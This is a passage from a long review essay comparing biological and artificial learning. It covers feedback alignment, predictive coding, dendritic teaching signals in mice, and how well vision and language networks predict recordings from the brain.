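One proposal, feedback alignment, allows the return route to have the wrong strength by replacing w2 in the gradient for w1 with a fixed random number b. If b is 1, the signal for w1 is −1 instead of −2, which still has the right sign. If b is −1, w1 starts to move the wrong way, and with small steps the output drops to about −1.7 before it recovers. But w2 is also changing, and it eventually turns negative. The output then reaches its target of 2, with w1 at about −2.43 and w2 at about −0.82. The method gets its name from the way the forward weight, w2, comes to have the same sign as the feedback weight, b.

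According to Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, the method works less well on hard problems, where it needs more neurons. In other schemes, the return route learns to match the forward one, for example by using random fluctuations in neurons' activity as a test signal.

In predictive coding, activity settles before the weights change. In the chain, w1x is a prediction of h, and w2h is a prediction of y. The teacher fixes y at 2, and h moves to the value that minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches. It settles at 0.9, between the 0.5 predicted from the input and the 1 that would give the correct output. This leaves a mismatch of 0.4 at h and 0.2 at y. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from times the mismatch at the unit it leads to, which gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for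 w1 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for w2. Both weights rise, as they do under backpropagation, but in a ratio of about 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

Predictive coding and backpropagation are closely related. The mismatch at h is w2 times the mismatch at y, and backpropagation uses the same relation to pass errors back. Max and colleagues explain that the weight changes also become identical if the predictive coding network computes them using the activity it had before the target arrived. Predictive coding does not by itself solve the weight transport problem, though, because the mismatch at y has to reach h through a connection of strength w2 to pull h from 0.5 to 0.9.

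Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that the brain needs dendrites for learning, even if groups of simple units can compute whatever a neuron computes. Their reason is that a neuron with several compartments can carry an ordinary signal and a teaching signal at the same time.

In one such model, by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, the inputs to a dendrite predict the cell body's activity. A teaching input to the cell body pushes its activity away from that prediction. Each synapse on the dendrite then changes in proportion to this difference multiplied by the activity reaching the synapse. For example, if the dendrite predicts five spikes a second and the teaching input raises the rate to seven, the active synapses strengthen until the dendrite alone can produce seven.

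Galloni and colleagues instead compute the error within the dendrite. Feedback from the next layer excites the dendrite, and nearby inhibitory cells learn to cancel this excitation. When a teaching signal changes activity in the next layer, the inhibition no longer matches the excitation, and the difference acts as the error. With this method, a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells learned to classify handwritten digits.

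### Looking for teaching signals in mice

These proposals need vectorized teaching signals, which differ from neuron to neuron. Such signals are hard to find during an ordinary task because nobody knows which neurons should become more active for the animal to do better. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing those neurons themselves. The figures here come from their January 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*.

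The researchers recorded layer 5 pyramidal neurons, the type of cell that Beniaguev and his co-authors simulated, in the mouse retrosplenial cortex. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten neurons and randomly divided them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The mouse watched a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the P+ neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the P− neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The mice succeeded on 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six, compared with 50% by chance. P− neurons became less active over this time, while P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

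The neurons contained a fluorescent protein that lit up when calcium entered them, which is a sign of activity. The researchers used a microscope to measure its brightness at two points on the apical dendrite, one near the cell body and one just below the tuft. They used the measurement near the cell body as a proxy for the cell body's activity. Both points usually lit up together, but their relative brightness varied. The researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of the upper response from the lower one, and they recorded each event's residual, which is how far it fell above or below the line. If the line predicted 3 and the upper response was 4, the residual was +1, meaning that the dendrite was more active than usual for that level of activity in the cell body.

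The residuals in P+ and P− neurons changed in opposite directions as the mouse did better or worse. When the pattern was turning towards the target, residuals were higher in P+ neurons than in P− neurons, and when it was turning away they were lower. If every neuron received the same error signal, the residuals in both groups should have changed in the same direction. The result held in all six mice, and also when the analysis included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

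The effect was small, with an average difference between the groups of about 0.15 standard deviations. A classifier that used the residuals of all the recorded neurons could predict whether a trial was about to succeed or fail with 57% accuracy, compared with 49% on shuffled data. Neurons outside the two groups whose activity correlated with P+ or P− neurons had the same pattern of residuals as the group they resembled, although they had no effect on the screen. The signals may therefore have followed groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and not only each neuron's role in the task.

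To test whether the signals mattered for learning, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− neurons disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate in the later days was 56%, not reliably above chance. However, the light also reduced the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies to about a fifth. The researchers adjusted the target to allow for the lower activity, but silencing neurons this much could impair learning in ways unrelated to the signals.

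Francioni and colleagues see a resemblance to backpropagation, but the residuals depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking, not on how large it was. The results might also fit target propagation, a family of methods in which neurons receive a desired level of activity instead of an error. The researchers do not know where the signals come from, or whether the signals change synapses or only affect the neurons' activity at that moment. Max and colleagues add that the task was special and that the finding may not extend to other tasks. The experiment is good evidence that dendritic signals differ between neurons in a way useful for learning, but it does not show which learning rule the cortex uses.

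### A circuit with error neurons

Max and colleagues propose that separate neurons carry the errors. They build on reports of neurons, in several species and brain areas, that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. In their simulated circuit, pyramidal cells in layer 5 represent the stimulus and pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 represent errors. Representations pass between areas in one direction and errors in the other. Within each area, the error neurons send signals to nearby representation neurons, which adjust their synapses using the difference between the cell body's voltage and the voltage predicted from the dendrite's voltage, much as in the model by Urbanczik and Senn. Activity and learning run continuously, without separate phases.

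The researchers tested whether errors could pass through many areas by training the circuit to imitate artificial networks with fixed random weights. The largest of these had six layers, narrowing from 32 units to one. At every size, the circuit did about as well as an artificial network trained with backpropagation. Two earlier models that compute errors in dendrites did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas. The largest test is the least informative, because even backpropagation did poorly on it, and did about as well when it trained only the last three areas as when it trained all of them. Dendritic theories may also improve. In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim that a rule based on dendrites can learn complex image recognition across several cortical levels.

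The simulation avoided part of the weight transport problem. To save computing time, the researchers set each return weight to the matching forward weight plus some noise. They had shown earlier that a biologically plausible rule can learn such a match, but in most of these tests the program copied the weights. The simulated error neurons could also send both positive and negative signals, which a real neuron cannot do simply by firing, and its synapses could switch between excitation and inhibition.

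In one version of the circuit, the network learned well even though its weight changes differed in direction from those of backpropagation by up to 90 degrees, the angle at which two sets of changes have no direction in common. A circuit can be built on the principles of backpropagation without reproducing its weight changes, so the claim that the brain uses "a form of backpropagation" covers a wide range of theories. Max and colleagues accept that the cortex does not run the algorithm exactly as engineers do, and write in their conclusion that the hypothesis "remains controversial".

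In their model, random variation in the error neurons disrupted learning much more than the same amount in the representation neurons, because it could reverse the sign of an error. If the model is right, an experiment that adds noise to layers 2 and 3 of a real cortex should impair learning more than one that adds the same noise to layer 5.

### Are synaptic strengths parameters?

All these theories assume that synapses store what an animal has learned. The evidence supports this but is incomplete. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* reports an experiment that tracked dendritic spines in living animals as they learned to fear a tone and later lost that fear. The spines changed as the animals learned, and neighbouring spines competed. Even so, the paper describes synaptic change as a hypothesis about how the brain stores memories.

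Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), argues that synaptic strengths are dynamical variables, like the activity of neurons, and not parameters. A parameter stays fixed while a model runs and can be set to any value by the modeller, whereas a dynamical variable changes according to the model's own laws. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network of their neurons can compute any logical function, but only if someone chooses the right connections. Nobody chooses the connections in a brain. The genome does not list synaptic strengths, and experience changes them through particular biological processes, not arbitrarily. Brette therefore concludes that the brain is not programmable. He compares it to a pile of transistors, which is not a computer even though it could compute anything if someone wired it correctly.

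This is a good argument against describing the brain as a computer that evolution or experience has programmed. It is a weaker argument against comparing the brain to a network in training, whose weights also change according to a rule. In the two-weight chain, nobody chose the value 0.7 for w1; it resulted from the learning rule, the starting values and the example. During training, the weights are dynamical variables of a larger system that includes the training program. They become fixed parameters only when developers stop training and put the network to use.

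### Learning from a prompt

Most language models have fixed weights while in use, so a conversation does not change them, though developers may later train a new version. Animals do not separate learning from use in this way. Francioni's mice, for example, were learning from the same trials in which they used what they had learned. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) calls it unlikely that brains separate training from use the way backpropagation does.

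Engineers have a practical reason for the separation. Training a network only on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Animals forget too, but learning one skill does not usually erase the others.

A model with fixed weights can still appear to learn during a conversation, which is called in-context learning. If a user writes that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, then asks what 5 gives, a capable model will answer 15. If the examples in a different conversation are that 1 gives 4 and 2 gives 8, the same model will answer 20. The model processes each token with the same weights, but it also uses the activity it computed for earlier tokens, so the examples can influence the answer.

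Al Mubasher and Awad's general formula for networks that process sequences makes the distinction clear:

next state = F(current state, current input; θ)

Training changes a network's weights, whereas learning from a prompt changes only its state, which is the activity the network carries forward. Both can lead to the same answer, and pretraining may even give a model a procedure for using examples that resembles training. But a new conversation starts without the earlier state, so the model loses what it learned from the prompt. Some chat assistants save notes and add them to later prompts, which makes the effect last longer without changing any weights.

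A learned bias in a language model can therefore be in the weights or in the prompt. If pretraining linked a group with an attribute, the link is in the weights and can affect every conversation. A prompt can counteract that link, or introduce a new one, for as long as the text remains available to the model. The nearest human equivalent might be keeping an instruction in mind. But a person's synapses keep changing while they follow the instruction, so some of its effect may remain after they stop thinking about it.

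## Object recognition in visual cortex and in image networks

A brain and a network might learn by different rules and still represent the world similarly. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from object recognition, which in people and monkeys depends on a series of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. Neurons in V1, the first area, respond to edges in small parts of the scene. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last area, respond to complex shapes or particular kinds of object, and many keep doing so when the object moves, turns or changes size. This tolerance is hard to achieve because the same chair casts very different patterns of light on the eye when seen from above and from the side.

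### The first matches with monkey neurons

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues asked whether a network that recognises objects well would also predict the activity of IT neurons. They recorded from 168 sites in macaque IT while the animals viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-generated object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, and the objects varied in position, size and angle. The backgrounds were randomly chosen natural scenes, so a network could not identify a boat from the water around it.

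They first compared thousands of small convolutional networks with one to three layers and random weights. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the thresholds of the units. For each network, they trained a classifier to read the object's category from the output units, and fitted an encoding model to predict the neurons' responses. The networks that supported better classification also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among those found by searching for good classification. The best networks from that search predicted the responses as well as networks chosen directly for their fit to the neurons.

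Yamins and colleagues then searched for a larger network that could recognise objects about as well as people. They chose its design without using the neural data or the objects and backgrounds in the test. At the median IT site, its top layer explained 48.5% of the variance that was not noise (a correlation of about 70% of the noise ceiling). This was nearly twice as much as the best comparison model explained. The comparison models included the raw pixels, a standard set of computer-vision features, models of V1 and V2, and HMAX, an earlier model of the whole ventral stream. Each layer of the new network predicted IT better than the one before, while the middle layers predicted V4, the area that provides most of IT's input, well.

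The researchers also tested a hypothetical model given only the correct category of every object. It predicted IT activity less well than the network did. IT activity therefore reflects more than category, and the network captured some of that additional information.

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared how useful neurons and networks were for telling objects apart. Two macaques saw 1,960 images from seven categories for a tenth of a second each, and the researchers averaged the activity at each site over 47 showings of each image. For a fair comparison, they used 80 IT sites and 80 units from each network, and added noise to the units to match the noise in the recordings. Classifiers trained on the best network did as well as those trained on the IT sites. Classifiers trained on HMAX and the models of V1 and V2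 performed close to chance.

As encoding models, the networks explained about as much of the activity in IT as neurons in V4 did, but they may have explained different parts of it. Across IT sites, the scores of two of the networks had a correlation of 0.96, while the scores of the best network and V4 had a correlation of only 0.48. No network explained all of the explainable variance.

Cadieu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis and found that the apparent match between the networks and IT depended on fitting. The networks' own distances between objects differed from those in IT by more than noise could explain, but two of the networks came within the noise limit after the researchers fitted a linear transformation to the IT data. The researchers left open whether the networks and the brain used similar mechanisms.

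### What different networks learn in common

By 2021, many networks with different designs could predict activity in visual cortex. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that all the architectures it compared predicted human brain activity equally well once trained and fitted. This makes it hard to choose between them as models of the brain, but it might also mean that they all develop something in common with it.

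Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, looked for what different vision models' representations of objects have in common. They gave 22,248 object photographs to 162 models and measured how similarly each model represented every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. Animals might score high on one dimension, for example, and objects of a certain colour on another.

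The researchers measured how universal a dimension was by pairing it with its best match in every other model and averaging the agreement, after correcting for chance. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means the dimension appears in identical form in every model. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models.

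Volunteers looked at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions and found a recognisable theme much more often in the more universal ones. They judged 78% of the least universal dimensions to be neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions had a theme that was at least partly semantic, such as food or household objects.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting recordings from macaque IT, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models. This could be because some models are better in general, so Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half was better at predicting both IT recordings and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. It predicted people's choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37%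 for the other half and 33% for guessing.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shared visual world. The things in photographs fall into kinds, and any system that learns enough about how things look, whether a network or a monkey, will come to represent them. In support, they found no reliable relation between a model's average universality and its size, accuracy or architecture, and training on a larger collection of photographs made no difference.

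The visual world cannot fully explain the convergence, because a network's task matters too. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture. The researchers acknowledge that most available models were built for tasks that people find useful, so some of the convergence may come from people's choice of tasks. The universal dimensions also contributed no more to a model's own similarity structure than other dimensions did, so a large part of what each model represents is specific to that model.

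### Texture, shape and metamers

Image networks tend to rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 using pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually called it a cat, whereas networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually called it an elephant. The difference rarely shows in ordinary photographs, because things shaped like cats nearly always have fur.

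The bias depends on training. The same group trained a network on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists, which made texture a poor guide to the object, and the network came to rely much more on shape. In 2021 they reported that some networks trained on much larger collections of images were also more like people in their use of shape and their ability to recognize distorted pictures. But these networks still tended to get different images wrong than people did.

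Texture might even explain part of the match with the brain. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture-like features that both represent, rather than to an object's overall form. If that is correct, a network could have a high alignment score and still lack the feature people depend on most to name an object.

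Metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart, reveal another difference. For a unit that only adds two inputs, the pair 3 and 1 is a metamer of the pair 1 and 3, since both add to 4. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for whole layers of a network by adjusting noise until a layer's activity nearly matched its activity for a natural picture. The network then gave the adjusted noise the same label as the picture.

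If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should also have recognised its metamers. They often could not when the metamers were made from late layers. Metamers from networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their input were easier to recognise, but people still did worse than the networks. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that each network ignores some things that other networks do not.

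A network's score on standard comparisons with the brain poorly predicted whether people could recognise its metamers. This is not very surprising, because testing an encoding model on natural images shows how a network responds to those images, which almost never include metamers of this kind.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model can also miss parts of a network that have no counterpart in the brain. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and a neuron always responds exactly as A does. The regression can then predict the neuron perfectly from A alone, giving B a weight of zero. The network gets a perfect score even though B resembles nothing in the recording. Running the regression in the other direction reveals the mismatch, because the neuron's responses predict A but not B.

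Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar ran this reverse test on macaque IT. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes, against indoor or outdoor backgrounds. They added 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and artistic variations, which keep much of an object's shape but change its surface. Their earlier conference summary, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in two macaques as the animals told pairs of objects apart. They also collected answers from 80 people.

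The networks' units predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the units. *Reverse Predictivity*, the preprint of the study, reports that networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When the researchers used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. If noisy recordings or a weak regression method had caused the asymmetry, it should have appeared in the comparison between monkeys too.

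It does not by itself show whether the unpredictable units are unlike anything in the brain. The researchers recorded from only a few hundred sites in IT, which contains many millions of neurons. A unit that these sites could not predict might resemble neurons elsewhere in IT. The neurons sampled in two monkeys could also match each other well without covering everything IT represents.

Muzellec and Kar call the network units that IT activity can predict "common" and those it cannot "unique". In the conference summary, they compared the best-predicted tenth of the units in each network with the worst-predicted tenth. The best-predicted units were better at predicting how accurately people and macaques told the objects apart, across different object categories. Similarly, when one monkey's neurons were used to predict another's, the best-predicted neurons were better at predicting human performance.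 This strengthens the case that the common units capture something the brain uses for recognition. An ablation experiment that switches off the unique units could test whether the network itself depends on them.

Some of the usual ways of improving a network made the asymmetry worse. According to *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, a summary of a talk by Muzellec, increasing a network's capacity or optimising it for a single task improved its predictions of the neurons but made its units harder to predict from them. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved prediction in both directions. Muzellec still regards artificial networks as the strongest available hypotheses about how the brain works.

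Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network spreads its activity over different dimensions. If the dimensions are in order of how much variance they carry, the variance often falls off roughly as a power of the rank:

variance of dimension i ∝ i^(−α)

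The tenth dimension carries a tenth as much variance as the first when α is 1, but only about a thirtieth as much when α is 1.5, so a higher α puts more of the activity in the first few dimensions. The researchers added a term to the training objective that pushed one layer of the network towards a chosen α. They never trained the network on neural data.

With the highest values of α, the share of the units' variance that IT neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%, but the network predicted the neurons less well. This loss seems substantial, although Kostousov and colleagues describe it as modest. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%, which suggests that the share of the neurons' variance the network could explain fell from about half, or more, to about a third.

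The experiment shows that the asymmetry depends on training, but it is weaker evidence that the network became more like a brain. Activity that varies along fewer dimensions is easier to predict from almost any rich set of signals, so the reverse score might have risen even if the network's features were no closer to those in IT.

The match also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, a conference poster, compared 38 networks with IT recordings from two macaques using the same 1,320 images. The networks predicted the neurons less well when the monkeys were actively telling objects apart than when they were only looking, even though the networks had been trained to recognise objects. Scores from passive viewing may therefore overstate how well the networks capture active object recognition.

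### How a flexible fit can favour the wrong network

Suppose that network A represents the difference between animals and vehicles ten times as strongly as differences in colour, and that network B does the opposite. If the brain resembles A, a direct comparison of distances will score A higher. But a linear fit can stretch some of B's dimensions and shrink others, so that B may predict brain responses as well as A does, or even better when the data are limited and noisy.

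Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often the wrong network best predicts the data. They used 4.5 million trials in which people chose the odd one out of three objects. Such judgements are easier to simulate realistically than neural recordings. The researchers fitted 20 vision networks to these choices with a linear transformation, then used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices that were as variable as people's. They then fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch. If the method worked, the network that had generated the choices should have predicted new ones best.

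Avitan and Golan repeated this with each network as the source of the data, running 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The method was far more accurate than that and improved with more data, but its accuracy levelled off below 80% even with millions of trials. The errors were systematic, in that the method tended to pick certain networks even when others had generated the data. They attribute these errors mainly to how fitting changed the networks' similarity structure and to differences in how many dimensions the networks had after fitting.

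The exact figure applies to this task and these 20 networks, and recordings from neurons might give a better or worse one. The simulations were also easier than a real comparison in one respect, because the correct answer was always among the candidates, whereas nobody thinks any existing network is an exact copy of the visual system. Less flexible comparisons were better at telling the networks apart but worse at predicting people's choices, so a researcher who wants both has to compromise.

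### Decoding alignment without encoding alignment

Representational similarity analysis, which needs no fit, has the same problem. It compares the distances between patterns of activity, and two populations can produce the same distances from differently organised units. In one population, the first unit might respond only to the digit 3 and the second only to the digit 8, each with a strength of 1. The patterns for 3 and 8 are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.4 apart. In another population, the first unit might respond to both digits with a strength of 1, and the second only to 3, with a strength of 1.4. The patterns are then (1, 1.4) and (1, 0), which are also 1.4 apart.

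Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this situation in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. Two populations have decoding alignment when the same stimuli can be told apart from the activity of either one. Encoding alignment means that the individual units in each population divide up the work in a similar way. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra training objective that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

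| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The first two rows compare each group with the ordinary networks. The standard measure showed no difference between the groups, although a measure based on the similarity between units' responses changed greatly. The specialised networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, so the difference slightly affected behaviour outside the training conditions. In recordings from the mouse retina and V1, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the standard measures close to their maximum, so a high score can leave most of a population unexamined.

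Image networks can also predict the activity of regions of the human brain that respond most strongly to one category, such as faces, bodies or places. Some units in these networks have similar preferences, but *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for an encoding model to make the predictions. A network that predicts a face region therefore does not necessarily have a face region of its own.

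### The dispute over prediction

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a general case against judging models by prediction. Researchers usually test networks on large collections of images in which many features vary together, so a good score does not show which feature was responsible. To find out, researchers have to vary shape while holding texture constant, as an experimental psychologist would.

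Bowers and colleagues review many findings of this kind, from psychology experiments on human vision, and conclude that networks account for almost none of them. They want researchers to build models that explain such experiments instead of competing for the highest predictive score.

The paper appeared with replies from other researchers. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that artificial networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network counts against that network, not the whole approach. They pointed out that a network can process any image, including the ones psychologists design, whereas many psychological theories make no prediction about a new photograph. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others objected that the critics had not offered a better model. They proposed adding more experiments to Brain-Score, a shared set of tests, so that every model would be tested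 on all of them.

Both replies accept that natural images are not enough. The remaining dispute is over how much the failures should count now. Golan's reply has the same weakness as Doerig and colleagues' defence of networks, which appealed to Lakatos. A research programme is hard to refute if its supporters can blame every failure on a particular model. Researchers can answer this objection by saying in advance which results would count against each model.

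One way to do so is to look for images on which rival models disagree. In a review described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte recommend designing or selecting such "controversial stimuli". The cat with elephant skin is an example, because a shape-based model and a texture-based model predict different responses to it. At least one of the models must be wrong about each neuron or person tested, whatever their scores on ordinary photographs.

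### Treating a network as another animal

The other line of reply is that a model cannot be expected to match any brain perfectly, because no two brains are identical. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should differ from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another. To apply that standard, researchers need to know which transformations relate one brain to another.

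Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, call these transformations the inter-animal transform class. They define it as the smallest set of functions that maps activity between the animals of a population as accurately as possible. Yamins, whose linear regressions began this line of work, is a coauthor. The class can't be limited to pairing each neuron with exactly one neuron in another animal, because even the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. It still has to be restricted, because an unrestricted function might also map one brain area onto another. The researchers use the same class to map activity between the network and the brain in both directions.

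The study began with simulated animals, which were copies of one network trained from different random starting points. A linear fit related the activity of the same layer in two copies only moderately well, because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its total input. The total inputs themselves were almost linearly related between the two copies.

Suppose, for example, that three images give a unit in one animal total inputs of 0, 1 and 2, and a unit in another animal double those inputs, 0, 2 and 4. If firing rates grow exponentially with the input, the rates are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4 in the first animal and 1, 7.4 and 55 in the second. A straight line through the first two pairs of rates predicts 25 for the third image instead of 55. Taking logarithms of the first animal's rates recovers its inputs. Doubling these gives the second animal's inputs, and applying the exponential then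 gives the correct rates.

Thobani and colleagues used the same three steps, with the function that their units applied. Their method predicted activity in other copies and distinguished the layers better than linear regression did. A flexible network trained on a million activity patterns was hardly more accurate, and it blurred the differences between layers. Matching individual units was worse at both. The researchers report that their method also predicted activity accurately and clearly separated brain areas in recordings from mice and people.

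This is an encouraging answer to Avitan and Golan's problem, because it suggests that a method can predict well without making every network look alike. But the simulated animals all had the same architecture, which made them an easier case than real brains. Nobody yet knows the true class for any species, and the researchers had to choose the best of several familiar methods instead of searching all possible transformations.

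Better mappings also do not resolve Bowers's objection about the images. If fur and the shape of a cat always appear together in them, a network that responds to fur could match a monkey's visual cortex as well as another monkey's does, even under the strictest mapping. Researchers have to establish the mapping between animals and then apply it to images that separate the two features.

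## Language processing in the brain and in language models

Only humans understand sentences, so researchers who compare language models with the brain have to record from people rather than from monkeys, which they use to study object recognition. They use fMRI or electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of a patient's brain, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures. Many studies focus on the language network, a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

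### Predicting words and predicting brain activity

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. One group read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner, patients with ECoG electrodes read single sentences one word at a time, and another group listened to five-minute stories in an fMRI scanner. The models ranged from simple ones such as GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers (a static word vector) in every context, to transformers, the most complex. For each model, the researchers fitted encoding models to the language network and reported the best layer's score as a share of the noise ceiling.

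GPT2-XL, a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next word, came close to 100% of the ceiling for the passages and the single sentences, but reached 32% for the stories. Earlier models had typically explained no more than 30% to 50% of the predictable signal, and GloVe did poorly on all three sets. The ceilings were low. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so even a model that reached it would leave about 90% of the variation in the recordings unexplained, most of it presumably noise.

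Schrimpf and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the next word in a new text. Models that did this better were also better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.44, and how long people took to read each word. Models that did better on other language tasks were not better at predicting brain activity. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, which it uses to extract meaning.

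A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' scores. The models also differed in size, architecture and training text, so the correlation could be due to anything that tends to accompany better language modeling.

### Deeper layers and later responses

A high score for a whole model does not show whether its successive steps resemble those in the brain. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) looked for this resemblance using ECoG recordings from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They fitted a separate encoding model for each combination of electrode, GPT2-XL layer and time point, with 48 layers and 161 time points between two seconds before a word began and two seconds after. They then found when each layer best predicted brain activity.

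In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, early layers predicted brain activity best near the start of the word, and later layers predicted it best afterwards. For words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it predicted best was 0.85 in this region and above 0.9 in two areas of the temporal lobe. In the temporal pole, this time moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word for the first layer to about 400 milliseconds after it for the last. An area close to the auditory cortex, where speech processing begins, showed no reliable relation between depth and timing. The results were similar for words that GPT2-XL had failed to predict, and for another model, Llama 2.

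Goldstein and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that early layers represent the previous word, late layers represent the current one, and the layers between them are a simple blend. They replaced the middle layers with 10,000 sets of artificial ones, each made by mixing the activity of the first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers followed the timing of brain activity more closely. Representations built from traditional linguistic categories, such as speech sounds and parts of speech, predicted the recordings less well and did not reproduce the timing. The researchers accept that a different version of these features might do better.

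Neighbouring layers of a transformer have similar activity, so 48 layers are not 48 independent pieces of evidence. A further analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients still found the relation. The relation is harder to interpret, because any system that starts with a word and gradually combines it with its context would represent the word first and the combination later, whichever steps it used. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a transformer spreads the sequence over layers and can process many words in parallel, whereas a single brain area seems to go through the sequence one word at a time. They suggest that a network with loops might be a better model of how the brain processes language.

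### Which simpler features explain the scores

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of recordings from the 2021 study in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Idan Blank, a senior author on the reanalysis, also coauthored the 2021 study.

They began with how researchers had split the data for fitting and testing the encoding models. In the 2021 study and several later ones, researchers chose the test sentences at random, so the fitting data often included neighbouring sentences from the same passage. This is a problem because fMRI signals change slowly, and two recordings made a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. Suppose a voxel's signal happens to be 3 units higher than usual throughout one passage. If the regression can identify which passage a test sentence came from, it can predict the extra 3 units without using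 the sentence's meaning. GPT2-XL's activity makes this possible because the model processes each sentence together with the earlier ones in its passage.

To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no linguistic information. It gave neighbouring sentences in the same passage similar codes, and sentences in different passages unrelated codes. With randomly chosen test sentences, this model predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage-reading experiments and 63% in the other. Some of this overlap could reflect the brain's response to the topic, which sentences in the same passage share, but a random split cannot separate that response from the slow signal.

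Keeping whole passages out of the fitting data removes the problem. With this split, the layers of GPT2-XL that had predicted best with the random split tended to predict worst. For the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

Feghhi and colleagues also used the new split to re-examine a surprising result from 2021. Models with random weights had scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer architecture was brain-like even before training. In the passage recordings, two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage, accounted for almost everything that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict.

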